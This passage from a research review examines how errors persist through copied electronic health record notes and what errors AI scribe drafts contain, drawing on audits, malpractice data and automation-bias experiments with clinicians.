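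Several of Bell's respondents described long-lasting errors in their records. One had complained of difficulty breathing for more than three months, but the notes from each visit recorded normal breathing. Another had been sober for six years but was still listed as a social drinker, and said that new doctors believed it.

Suppose a note contains a false sentence, and each author who copies the note corrects that sentence with probability *c*, the catch rate for pasted text. If each author's chance of catching the error does not depend on what earlier authors did, the sentence survives *n* copies with probability (1 − *c*)^*n*.

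| Copies made, one per day | Chance the error survives if *c* = 0.1 | Chance the error survives if *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 81% | 49% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% |
| 4 | 66% | 24% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% |

If each author catches 10% of errors, an error is more likely than not to remain in the note after five days. If each catches 30%, the chance falls to about one in six. On average, the error will appear in 3.7 of the five copied notes at the 10% rate and 1.9 at the 30% rate. These values of *c* are illustrative. Grattan and colleagues counted errors in signed notes, not those residents had corrected before signing, so a catch rate can't be calculated from their data.

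The formula is probably optimistic, because authors quickly correct the easy errors and leave the ones that are hard to see. Suppose half of all errors are like "lungs clear," which nothing in the chart contradicts, and nobody ever corrects them. Authors correct each of the others with probability 0.6 each time they copy the note. The average catch rate on the first day is still 0.3, but just over 50% of the errors survive five copies instead of 17%.

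The authors' decisions are unlikely to be independent, either. A resident who missed an error on Tuesday will often write Wednesday's note too, and may trust the sentence more because they already signed it. A corrected error can also return if someone copies from an older note. But a new doctor who examines the patient from scratch might be far more likely than the previous author to notice a problem.

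Residents also create new errors while old ones persist. If they add an average of *a* errors to each note and correct a share *c* of those they inherit, the number per note eventually settles at *a*/*c*, where additions equal corrections. Grattan's average of three errors per note would fit residents who add 0.3 errors per note and correct 10% of inherited ones, or residents who add 0.9 and correct 30%. Better review would help most in the first case, while preventing new errors would matter more in the second.

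How errors build up during a stay could help distinguish these possibilities. In this model, a patient's fifth note would contain 41% of the eventual number of errors if the catch rate were 0.1, and 83% if it were 0.3, so poor review should make errors accumulate over a long stay. Grattan and colleagues found no relationship between the total number of errors and how long the patient had been in the hospital, and temporal errors increased only weakly (correlation 0.15). This is some evidence against a steady buildup of old errors. But most of the errors were omissions, and many of those may have concerned recent orders, which could be missing from a note on any day of the stay.

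### Evidence of harm

A false statement in a note usually harms a patient only if a clinician reads it, believes it and makes a different decision because of it. Many errors never change a decision, so error counts alone are a poor measure of how much harm copying does. An invented ear examination in the note of a patient with stomach pain may affect nobody, but the wrong dose in a plan could affect the patient the same day. One of Bell's respondents found a tenfold dosing error in a note that another physician was using for an infusion.

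In *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013) started with missed diagnoses. They searched the records of two health systems for primary care visits followed within 14 days by an unplanned hospitalization or another visit. Doctors reviewed all of these visits and a random sample of other visits as controls. They found 190 cases in which the information available at the first visit should have led the clinician toward the right diagnosis.

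In 14 of those cases (7.4%), the clinician had copied earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. Reviewers judged that copying mistakes contributed to the diagnostic error in five of the 14 (35.7%), or 2.6% of all the diagnostic errors. They found problems with the medical history in 56.3% of cases and with the physical examination in 47.4%. In 29 cases, the clinician had failed to review earlier documentation, nearly six times the number in which copying contributed. This gives some support to Steinkamp and colleagues' argument that one benefit of copying is that it puts old information where the next clinician will see it.

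The five cases are direct evidence that copying can contribute to a missed diagnosis, but they depend on one reviewer's judgment. When a second reviewer assessed a tenth of all the cases, the two agreed only moderately on what had gone wrong (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance). The reviewers also knew how each case had turned out, which can make an earlier mistake look more important than it was.

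Singh and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 visits without a diagnostic error but do not report how often clinicians copied notes in them, so the study can't show whether copying makes diagnostic errors more likely. If clinicians had copied notes in 7.4% of those visits as well, there would be no association between copying and errors. The visits also date from 2006 and 2007, so the share of diagnostic errors involving copying could be quite different now.

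Later writing on copying sometimes cites the 35.7% without the small denominator behind it. Al Bahrani and Medhi (2023), in *Copy-Pasting in Patients’ Electronic Medical Records (EMRs)*, give 35.7% as the share of physicians' workflow that relies on copying and, elsewhere, as the share of physicians who use it. They also attribute more than 36% of errors to copying mistakes, about 14 times the share in Singh's cases. They are more cautious about harm, concluding that direct evidence of a risk to patient safety remains limited.

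#### Malpractice claims

Malpractice claims include cases of serious harm that ordinary chart reviews might take years to find. In *Electronic health record-related events in medical malpractice claims*, Graber, Siegal and colleagues (2019) examined cases coded in 2012 and 2013 in a large database run by CRICO, the malpractice insurance program for Harvard's medical institutions. They found 248 that involved health information technology, less than 1% of the total. More than 80% of the 248 involved moderate or severe harm, but copied text was only one of several technology problems in these cases. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues, 2025) lists failed alerts, incompatible systems and misrouted data among the others.

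Insurers report more specific figures. CRICO found EHR-related issues in about 1% of cases closed between 2017 and 2021. About a third of those, or about 0.3% of all cases, involved copied or pre-populated text. *EHRs Continue to Lead to Medical Malpractice Suits*, from the insurer The Doctors Company, lists copying or pre-populated text as a factor in 29 of 216 EHR-related claims (13%). The gap between a third and 13% may be due as much to how each company's staff code claims as to any difference in the notes.

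In *Identifying Electronic Health Record Contributions to Diagnostic Error in Ambulatory Settings* (Krevat, Samuel and colleagues, 2023), physicians read summaries of 238 outpatient claims that CRICO had coded as involving both a diagnosis and the EHR. They judged the EHR a potential contributor to the diagnostic error in 122. Only eight of those (6.6%) involved a documentation error, while 112 involved the testing stage. Problems with ordering tests, carrying them out and interpreting the data were all far more common than documentation errors. However, the physicians didn't review the full records, and a summary may not mention that a misleading sentence came from an old note.

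Graber, Krevat and CRICO all used CRICO's data, so their estimates are not independent. Claims can't be used to measure how often copying harms patients. Only about 1% of adverse events due to negligence lead to a claim, according to an estimate in a commentary published with the article by Singh and colleagues. Cases with clear documentary evidence are also more likely to lead to claims. The share of claims involving copied text could therefore be too high, since identical paragraphs in successive notes are easy to show to a court, or too low, if nobody notices that a sentence is copied.

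Claims that involve copying are more likely to end in payment, according to CRICO's *Copy and Paste Risk*. Cases with an EHR user issue closed with payment about 23% more often than other cases, and those with copying were about 18% more likely to do so than other EHR cases. The average payment, around $450,000, did not differ significantly from that in other cases. These figures don't prove that copying caused the injury. Tewfik and colleagues note that poor records make a negligence claim harder to defend, so an insurer may settle because copied text undermines the doctor's credibility, even if it had no effect on treatment.

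Adam Schaffer, a hospitalist at Brigham and Women's Hospital and a clinical analytics specialist at CRICO, describes how copying could contribute to a missed diagnosis even when every pasted fact is true. A doctor who carries forward yesterday's reasoning may attribute a new symptom to a condition the patient already has and never consider another cause. An audit that compares the note with orders and test results would not count that as an error.

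#### Which studies could show that copying causes harm

Wang and colleagues (2023) studied copying in the notes of patients with hospital-acquired conditions, and Grattan and colleagues cite that work among studies linking heavy duplication to hospital-acquired infections and readmissions. Outdated notes could lead to worse care, but patients who get an infection also stay longer, which gives their doctors more notes to copy, and sicker patients may have both more copying and more infections. To make a causal explanation more convincing, researchers would at least have to measure copying before the infection began and compare patients who were equally ill at that point.

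To show that a copied error harmed a particular patient, an investigator could use the origin log to trace the false sentence, establish that a clinician read it before making the decision, and ask whether a correct note would have led to different care. Grattan and colleagues recommend that hospitals look for copying errors in this way whenever they investigate an adverse event. Such an investigation can support a causal claim about a single case, but without a comparison group it can't show how often copying causes or prevents harm.

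To test how clinicians respond to a copied error, researchers could randomly assign them a simulated chart with or without one false sentence, then compare their decisions. Worse decisions among clinicians who saw the false sentence would show that it caused harm to their judgment, but the experiment would not measure how often such a sentence affects a real patient's care or how often a colleague catches the mistake in time.

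To learn whether patients would be better off with less copying, researchers would have to change how much clinicians copy. The strongest design would randomly choose which hospital wards restrict copying, or when each ward starts. Studies of an actual restriction, such as the one by Cheng and colleagues (2022), come closer to this than comparisons of patients whose doctors happened to copy more or less. A before-and-after comparison is weaker than a randomized trial because other changes in the hospital could affect the results. Even a randomized trial would measure only the net effect of a restriction, including any harm from information that clinicians no longer carried forward, so finding no difference would not mean that copied errors are harmless.

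## Why might review of AI drafts follow the same pattern, and why might it not?

For years, doctors have signed notes that contained copied errors and unsupported template text, even though the rules made them responsible for the whole note. The rules for AI drafts also rely on the signer to catch errors. Whether this works better for AI drafts depends on why doctors missed errors before and whether the same reasons apply to text from a language model.

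### What official guidance asks of the reviewer

Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analyzed 74 official English-language documents relevant to AI scribes, gathered up to May 2026 from health departments, regulators and health systems. Only 13 deal directly with scribes or AI-written notes, and in those the central safeguard is review by the clinician. Atiku calls this arrangement a "drafting fiction." As with a legal fiction, everyone treats the text as provisional until a clinician's authentication turns it into a medical record.

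The documents describe the duty to review in different ways. A leaflet from the Royal Devon hospitals in England promises patients that clinicians will "always review the notes." The Australasian Institute of Digital Health tells clinicians to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete." Ontario's privacy commissioner also wants the software to flag text that nobody has reviewed and to block its disclosure until someone does.

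Few of the 13 documents specify how long a careful review should take or how clinics should protect time for it. Atiku also found that professional standards don't specify what clinicians should check the draft against, such as memory, the transcript or the recording. Replaying a 15-minute consultation takes about 15 minutes, which may be longer than writing the note would have taken. Checking against memory is much quicker, but clinicians can only catch errors about things they remember.

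Atiku coded the documents alone and did not study clinics, so the analysis can't show how clinicians review drafts. It does show that officials know review can fail. NHS England's guidance warns of automation bias, and an NHS testing center in South West England found errors in summaries from every product it tried.

### Why errors get past a reviewer

Checking a sentence takes more effort than accepting it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats reliance on AI as a choice that depends on this difference in effort. Two of its experiments, with 340 and 286 participants, varied how hard the AI's explanations were to understand. The explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on an AI more when its output takes more effort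 to check.

For the invented pneumonia patient, a reviewer can check for apixaban in seconds but has to go to the bedside to check "lungs clear". Each check takes the same effort whether the sentence came from yesterday's note or from a model.

As drafts improve, a clinician gains less from each check. Suppose one draft in 20 contains an important error, and a careful check takes three minutes and always finds it. The clinician then spends an average of one hour per error found. If only one draft in 100 contains such an error, the average is five hours. A clinician who checks less as the tool improves may be responding sensibly, but the remaining errors will then be more likely to be missed.

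#### Writing and editing

Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue in *From authoring to editing* that reviewing a note takes less thought than writing one. A trainee who writes a note has to decide what matters and fit the findings together, which requires slow, effortful reasoning (often called System 2). A fluent draft is easy to accept quickly (System 1). They also cite the generation effect, the finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they only review it.

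This argument has not been tested directly. Raka and colleagues acknowledge that no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in AI-written notes. The generation effect concerns learning, so it is better evidence that clinicians will remember less of a note they didn't write than that they will miss its errors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) cautions against blaming diagnostic errors mainly on fast thinking, because gaps in knowledge contribute about as much. A resident who doesn't know that a drug requires blood tests won't notice that the tests are missing from the plan, even when reading slowly.

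If Raka and colleagues are right, copying had already removed much of the benefit of writing. By 2022, residents in the intensive care unit that Grattan and colleagues studied typed or dictated only 9% of their notes' text. AI drafts could reduce that share further, and they may also shape what clinicians send. In *The effect of using a large language model*, a study of replies to patient messages, manual replies averaged 34 words, AI drafts 169, and replies written with the help of a draft 160.

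Early evidence suggests that skills can weaken when AI takes over part of a task. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centers that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When doctors worked without the AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. The study compared only the three months before the introduction with the three months after, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

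#### Missing information

A reviewer can see a false sentence in the draft and question it. To notice that an allergy is missing, the reviewer has to recall the consultation independently and compare that memory with the draft. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) suggests that automation bias could make omissions even harder to catch than visible mistakes.

Software also has trouble detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of using a language model to check a note against the transcript of the visit. When the flaw was added or altered content, the checkers scored the flawed note below an otherwise matching note 79% to 94% of the time. When the flaw was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

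These software checkers had the full transcript and did not get tired, so inattention can't fully explain missed omissions. People may still do better. A clinician who was worried about a patient's chest pain during the visit might notice at once that the note doesn't mention it.

### How strong is automation bias?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, provides the clearest measurement of automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast imaging findings that helps guide next steps. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a category for each image. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

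| Radiologists | Number | Correct rating when the advice was correct | Correct rating when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The very experienced radiologists, who had practiced for more than 15 years on average, were less swayed by the wrong advice than the others but still misread more than half of the cases where they received it.

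The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, so the two effects can't be separated. For example, if the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, good advice added 20 points and bad advice took away 40.

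Sánchez gives other reasons not to apply the figures directly to practice. The AI was simulated, its error rate far exceeded that of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients. Radiologists might have been more careful with real patients, but they might also have trusted a more accurate system even more.

Reading a mammogram also differs from reviewing a note. The radiologist makes one judgment with the whole image on the screen, while the clinician checks dozens of sentences after the conversation has ended. Some of those sentences are easier to judge than a mammogram, though. For example, the clinician may remember that the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy.

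Two experiments that did measure unaided performance also found that wrong advice does harm, but one found a different effect of experience than Dratsch did, and the other tested less experienced people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the share was 63% both with and without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

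Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students enter drug orders for nine simulated patients. One order for each patient was dangerous. The students missed the dangerous order in 49% of cases without computer alerts, and in 8% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one instead, they missed it in 78%. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

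An AI that fails to mark a cancer is the nearest parallel to a draft that leaves something out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it.

In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. A paragraph pasted from a colleague's note might therefore mislead a doctor about as much as one drafted by a model.

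### Does responsibility make people check?

Psychologists have tested several ways of getting people to check automated advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students performed a simulated flight task, alone or in pairs. An automated aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Telling students that they must verify the instructions had no detectable effect on their errors. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction or having students work in pairs.

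Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among students with ordinary training. But they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. If clinicians respond similarly, warning them about AI errors might help them catch false statements but not omissions.

Making people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding airline pilots accountable in a flight simulation did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

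In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked 93 people to choose job applicants with help from an AI dashboard. Warning participants that the system could make mistakes increased checking on some measures, but reminding them of their legal responsibility for the decision did not. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information about applicants, and the control group opened 8. However, the warned group did not choose more of the suitable applicants.

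However, Kupfer and colleagues cite an earlier flight simulation in which making participants responsible for overall performance or for accuracy reduced automation bias. Dratsch also suggested in the RSNA release that feeling accountable could help radiologists. The risk of losing a medical license is also a much stronger incentive than a sentence in an experiment's instructions. But the doctors who signed copied errors already faced that risk, and it evidently wasn't enough to keep their notes accurate.

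Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that formal responsibility is not the same as effective oversight. They think a clinician's ability to catch errors depends on the time and information available and on how the work is organized. They add that hospitals buy AI scribes to save time, which pressures clinicians to review quickly.

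### Where AI drafts differ from copied text

A doctor who pastes a paragraph has chosen it and probably knows where it came from, whereas an AI draft usually arrives without the doctor having chosen its text. The difference is smaller when a resident carries forward an entire note, since that takes little more thought than accepting a draft. Hospitals could also make it the default for the physician to write the note and the model to review it. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* favors this arrangement, partly because physicians do not reliably catch transcription errors.

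Copied text has usually been in a signed note before, so at least one clinician has had a chance to correct it. Nobody has checked a new sentence in an AI draft, so the first review matters more, although the clinician who signed the earlier note may not have checked the copied text much.

Errors in copied text can also be easier to spot than errors in AI drafts. A pasted note may refer to "day 3 of antibiotics" on day 5, or contain two plans that contradict each other. Atiku points out that a model's errors can appear in fluent, clinically plausible text. Preston and colleagues warn that a model could turn a tentative discussion into a definite action. If a doctor says "we could try a statin at some point" and the draft says "start statin," a reviewer can't detect the mistake from the wording alone.

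A scribe's draft, however, should contain fewer outdated statements than copied text, because it comes from today's conversation. This advantage may be modest, since temporal errors made up only 11% of the errors Grattan and colleagues found in copied text. It also doesn't apply to discharge summaries drafted from old notes, and it applies only partly to scribes that draw on the patient's record.

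The best reason to expect better review is that the clinician was at the visit. A resident who inherits a colleague's note has no memory of the examination it describes, but a doctor reviewing a scribe's draft has just had the conversation. This advantage fades if the doctor waits until the end of the day, after several similar consultations. Memory can also be wrong, as when Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Similarly, a doctor who nearly always asks about allergies could accept "no known allergies" in a draft without having asked this patient.

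Clinicians may also read text they didn't write more skeptically than their own. A resident who wrote yesterday's plan already believes it, but might doubt a plan labeled as AI-written. The experiment that attributed wrong advice to an AI or a human expert gives little support to this idea, but did not test how people review their own writing.

Any initial skepticism may wear off. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable. What a clinician has learned about a scribe's typical mistakes can also become outdated. The testing center in South West England found that suppliers' accuracy varied over time as they updated their software.

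### Five predictions

The record of copying and the experiments on automation lead to five predictions about AI drafts, some better supported than others.

1. Clinicians will rely on drafts more as their workload rises. The catch rate should be lower on a clinician's busy days than on the same clinician's quiet ones. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* supports this, reporting that people catch fewer errors when they have several tasks at once or are near the end of a shift. But interruptions and more complex cases made no difference to automation bias in Lyell's experiment, and workload barely affected how much residents copied. A lower edit rate on busy days would be only weak support, because the drafts on those days might have needed fewer changes.

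2. Omissions and plausible errors will survive review more often than conspicuous additions. Researchers can test this by planting errors of each kind in drafts and comparing the catch rates. Similar rates would count against the prediction.

3. Clinicians' own text will shrink over time. Some drop is inevitable when a draft replaces typing, so the real test is what happens afterward. The amount a clinician types or dictates per note should continue to fall with months of use, for visits of similar complexity. If it levels off after the first weeks, the prediction is wrong.

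4. Rules that make the signer responsible will not by themselves secure checking. A hospital that introduces such a rule, without adding time for review or making errors easier to find, should see little change in its catch rate. A large and lasting improvement from the rule alone would refute this.

5. Clinicians and software will reuse signed errors in later documents. To test this, researchers would identify errors in signed AI drafts and look for them in subsequent notes, referrals and discharge summaries. The prediction fails if the errors rarely reappear, or if the next clinician usually corrects them.

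## What do AI drafts get wrong?

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published the most detailed count so far of errors in unreviewed AI drafts. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes and found at least one verified error in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). The scribes had no access to a patient record, so some of these errors might not occur in a hospital that links its scribe to the EHR. If we exclude invented identities and invented dates, the two kinds of error that a record would most likely prevent, 24.8% of the notes still had an error.

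Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. The team used none of Composo's commercial products to count the errors and has published its prompts and findings. Still, Composo stands to gain if hospitals conclude that scribes need more evaluation.

### How the census counted errors

Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of UK primary care clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. Fox's team wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. The planted details do not explain the result, because 43.4% of the notes from the UK recordings contained a verified error, compared with 18.3% of the notes from the scenarios with planted details.

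A language model searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for any other errors. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then compared each of the 5,898 with the transcript, under instructions to reject it if they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. About one in ten, 618 findings, were upheld. Because some findings describe the same mistake, the team estimates that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors.

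A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 findings drawn at random, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample. But the two also judged all 13 candidates they saw that the models had rejected to be real errors. Either the models rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged. The result also depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a lenient standard, nearly every note in a sample contained an error.

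The share of notes with an error ranged from 21.3% for one product to 42.3% for another. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products, partly because the one with the lowest rate received a written transcript while the others worked from audio. About a fifth of that product's notes still contained a verified error even though it didn't have to recognize speech, so speech recognition mistakes can't explain all the errors.

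### Invented, altered and misplaced facts

The census grouped most of its findings into 17 clusters. These eight include the five largest:

| Kind of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | Ibuprofen for menstrual cramps became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient who gave his name as John Smith became a woman |
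| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice |
| Invented date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became a specific date in August 2026 |
| Examination during a remote visit | 42 | 10 | A note of a telephone call listed examination findings |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | The note reported a heart tracing that the patient had yet to book |
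| Options recorded as orders | 14 | 4 | A choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | The note recorded a splint that the doctor had decided against |

The medication errors include missing and invented facts. One note listed half the paracetamol dose the doctor had specified. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

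The software similarly invents identities by filling a gap with something plausible. When one patient's name was inaudible, the AI scribe inserted "Gemzar," the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Linking the scribe to the patient's record would provide the right name, but not an inaudible answer to a question the doctor asked that day.

Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations from telephone calls. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still had a physical examination section, which described the patient's rash. Berdahl and colleagues also found many unsupported examinations in ordinary emergency department notes, but probably because of default template wording such as "lungs clear". An AI scribe instead turns what the patient reported into what looks like the doctor's own observation, which is more specific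 than template wording and could be more convincing to the next reader.

The retracted treatment was a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still. The doctor proposed it and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two products recorded the spica as applied. Because all 11 findings come from this one consultation, they show that the error can happen but not how often. Errors that turn plans into completed actions are better documented. Preston and colleagues had warned of such errors, and the census found 46 cases of planned tests recorded as done or options recorded as orders. The cases came from all three products, and 44 were critical under the team's severity rubric, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety.

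The scribes' timing errors were mostly dates or years that nobody had mentioned, whereas copied text goes out of date. Some of the dates could be correct in normal use, since a scribe given the date of the visit can work out what "yesterday" means.

### Omissions and edits

Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings in Fox's census, a far smaller share than in earlier audits. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), researchers and medical residents read scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits aloud to one of two commercial AI scribes, with the residents playing the doctor. The residents then reviewed the 44 drafts and found 127 errors across 31 of them. Omissions accounted for 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

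Much of the gap between the two audits probably comes from differences in how strictly missing facts were judged. Fox's models upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, since it is easier to argue that a note didn't need a fact than that an invented fact is true. The results are more consistent when counted by note instead of by error. At least one verified omission appeared in 15.4% of Fox's notes, close to the 18% that physicians at the University of California, Davis reported for their own drafts.

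*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes that project. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered to try an AI scribe created 7,545 notes with it. They rated 356 of the drafts, typically about four hours after the visit.

| Problem in the draft | Drafts affected | Drafts where the physician saw a risk of serious harm |
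|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information that was misattributed or did not belong | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were the most common problem, but invented information more often posed a serious risk. In all, 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, and a third wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

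Taylor's physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts. The remaining 32% almost matches Fox's 31.3%, but this is weak corroboration because the two methods differ so much. Taylor's physicians relied on memory, so they could not report a missing detail that they had also forgotten. They also defined an omission as anything they would have included if they had written the note, a standard that varies between doctors.

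Error rates look much lower when researchers count sentences instead of whole notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), some of whom had ties to a vendor. In that study, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found invented information in 1.47% of the sentences. If such errors were scattered at random, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

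Video could help AI scribes capture facts that nobody says aloud. In a simulation by Menz and colleagues (2026), adding video removed almost all the omissions from the medication histories that scribes recorded, presumably because the video showed the medicines.

Taylor and colleagues also obtained the scribe company's data on how much physicians changed the drafts. The company counted every word added, deleted or replaced, and divided the total by the number of words in the finished note. The median change was 9.0% across the 960 notes with this measure, and physicians left 143 of those notes (14.9%) unedited. The average change per physician ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

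These figures are a poor measure of errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. They may have been adjusting the style or adding findings they had not said aloud. A physician can also fix a dangerous dose by changing one number. Taylor and colleagues do not report whether physicians corrected the identified errors, so the project does not show what share of errors physicians caught.

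### Errors that begin in the conversation

*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI scribes on recordings of four simulated visits. All six produced notes of good to excellent quality, but none was consistently free of errors. Some wrote excellent notes from slightly faulty transcripts, while others wrote slightly faulty notes from excellent transcripts. A clinician who checks only the transcript could therefore miss errors in the note.

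An AI scribe may also faithfully record a speaker's mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested two scribes on five scripted visits between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient. The interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. One scribe passed on 11 of them (55%) and the other 12 (60%).

The result depended on whose words the interpreter misreported. The scribes passed on 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in the patient's words, but 3 and 2 of the 10 errors in the clinician's. They may have given more weight to the clinician's original English, but the researchers could not determine the cause without the intermediate transcripts.

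These errors weaken the argument that a clinician can check a draft because they were in the room. In one scene, the clinician asked about bright red blood and black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both drafts recorded that the patient denied black stools. A clinician who spoke no Spanish would remember asking the question and hearing "no," so the draft would seem correct.

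In another scene, the patient's caregiver mentioned wheezing in Spanish, but the interpreter left it out. One AI scribe picked it up from the Spanish and included it in the draft. A clinician relying on the interpreter would not have heard about the wheezing and might delete it, thinking the scribe had made it up.

An accurate note can also hide a miscommunication. In one visit, the clinician advised taking Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both drafts recorded six hours, and Rabotin and colleagues did not count this as a propagated error.

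The experiment was small and used the scribe versions available in August 2025. The totals also depend on how to classify denials such as the one about black stools. Without them, the rates fall to 45% and 55%.

### Errors that begin in the chart

Models that summarize a chart make many of the same errors as scribes. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, examined summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of the summaries written by GPT-4, now several generations old, 33% had no errors, 42% contained hallucinations, and 47% omitted relevant information. Most errors had little potential for harm, with an average score of 0.57 out of 7, but inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part other clinicians act on.

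Besides introducing its own errors, a model can repeat errors that were already in the chart, and copying creates many opportunities for this. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* reports that about 80% of an EHR is free text and describes a drafting system that works from the clinical notes. Roughly half or more of an inpatient progress note is pasted or repeats earlier text, so such a model reads many sentences that weren't written for the day of the note.

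The simplest way for an AI draft to inherit an error is for the model to faithfully repeat a false sentence from a note it is summarizing. A model could also treat repetition as confirmation, for example by taking the copied "lungs clear" in the invented pneumonia case as more reliable because it appears more than once.

Third, a draft can get dates wrong. The earlier version of Epic's tool, described by Small, Austrian and colleagues, built its draft partly from the differences between consecutive days' notes. In the pneumonia case, the patient came off oxygen on Tuesday, but the outdated sentence about it was still in Wednesday's note. If a resident deleted that sentence on Thursday, the day the patient went home, the change would first appear in Thursday's note, and the draft could state that she came off oxygen on the day of discharge. Her family doctor might reasonably worry that the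 hospital had sent her home too soon.

Better inputs could prevent some of these errors. A model given the nursing observations and medication record could detect that the oxygen had stopped and the apixaban had started, much as one of Rabotin's scribes recovered the wheezing from the original Spanish. But the chart contains nothing the model could use to check the statement "lungs clear."

To test directly whether drafts inherit errors from the chart, researchers could plant a false sentence in one day's note, copy it into the following days' notes, and compare the resulting draft with one from an otherwise identical chart. They could also vary the number of copies to see whether repetition makes the model more likely to include the error. Rabotin and colleagues used planted errors in this way for speech. Most evaluations of chart-based drafts instead check whether the draft summarizes the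 chart well. A reviewer who compares the draft with the chart will notice an invented diagnosis, but will notice an inherited one only if another part of the chart contradicts it. A draft could therefore get a perfect score for faithfulness and still repeat every copied error in the chart.

### Comparisons with clinicians' own writing

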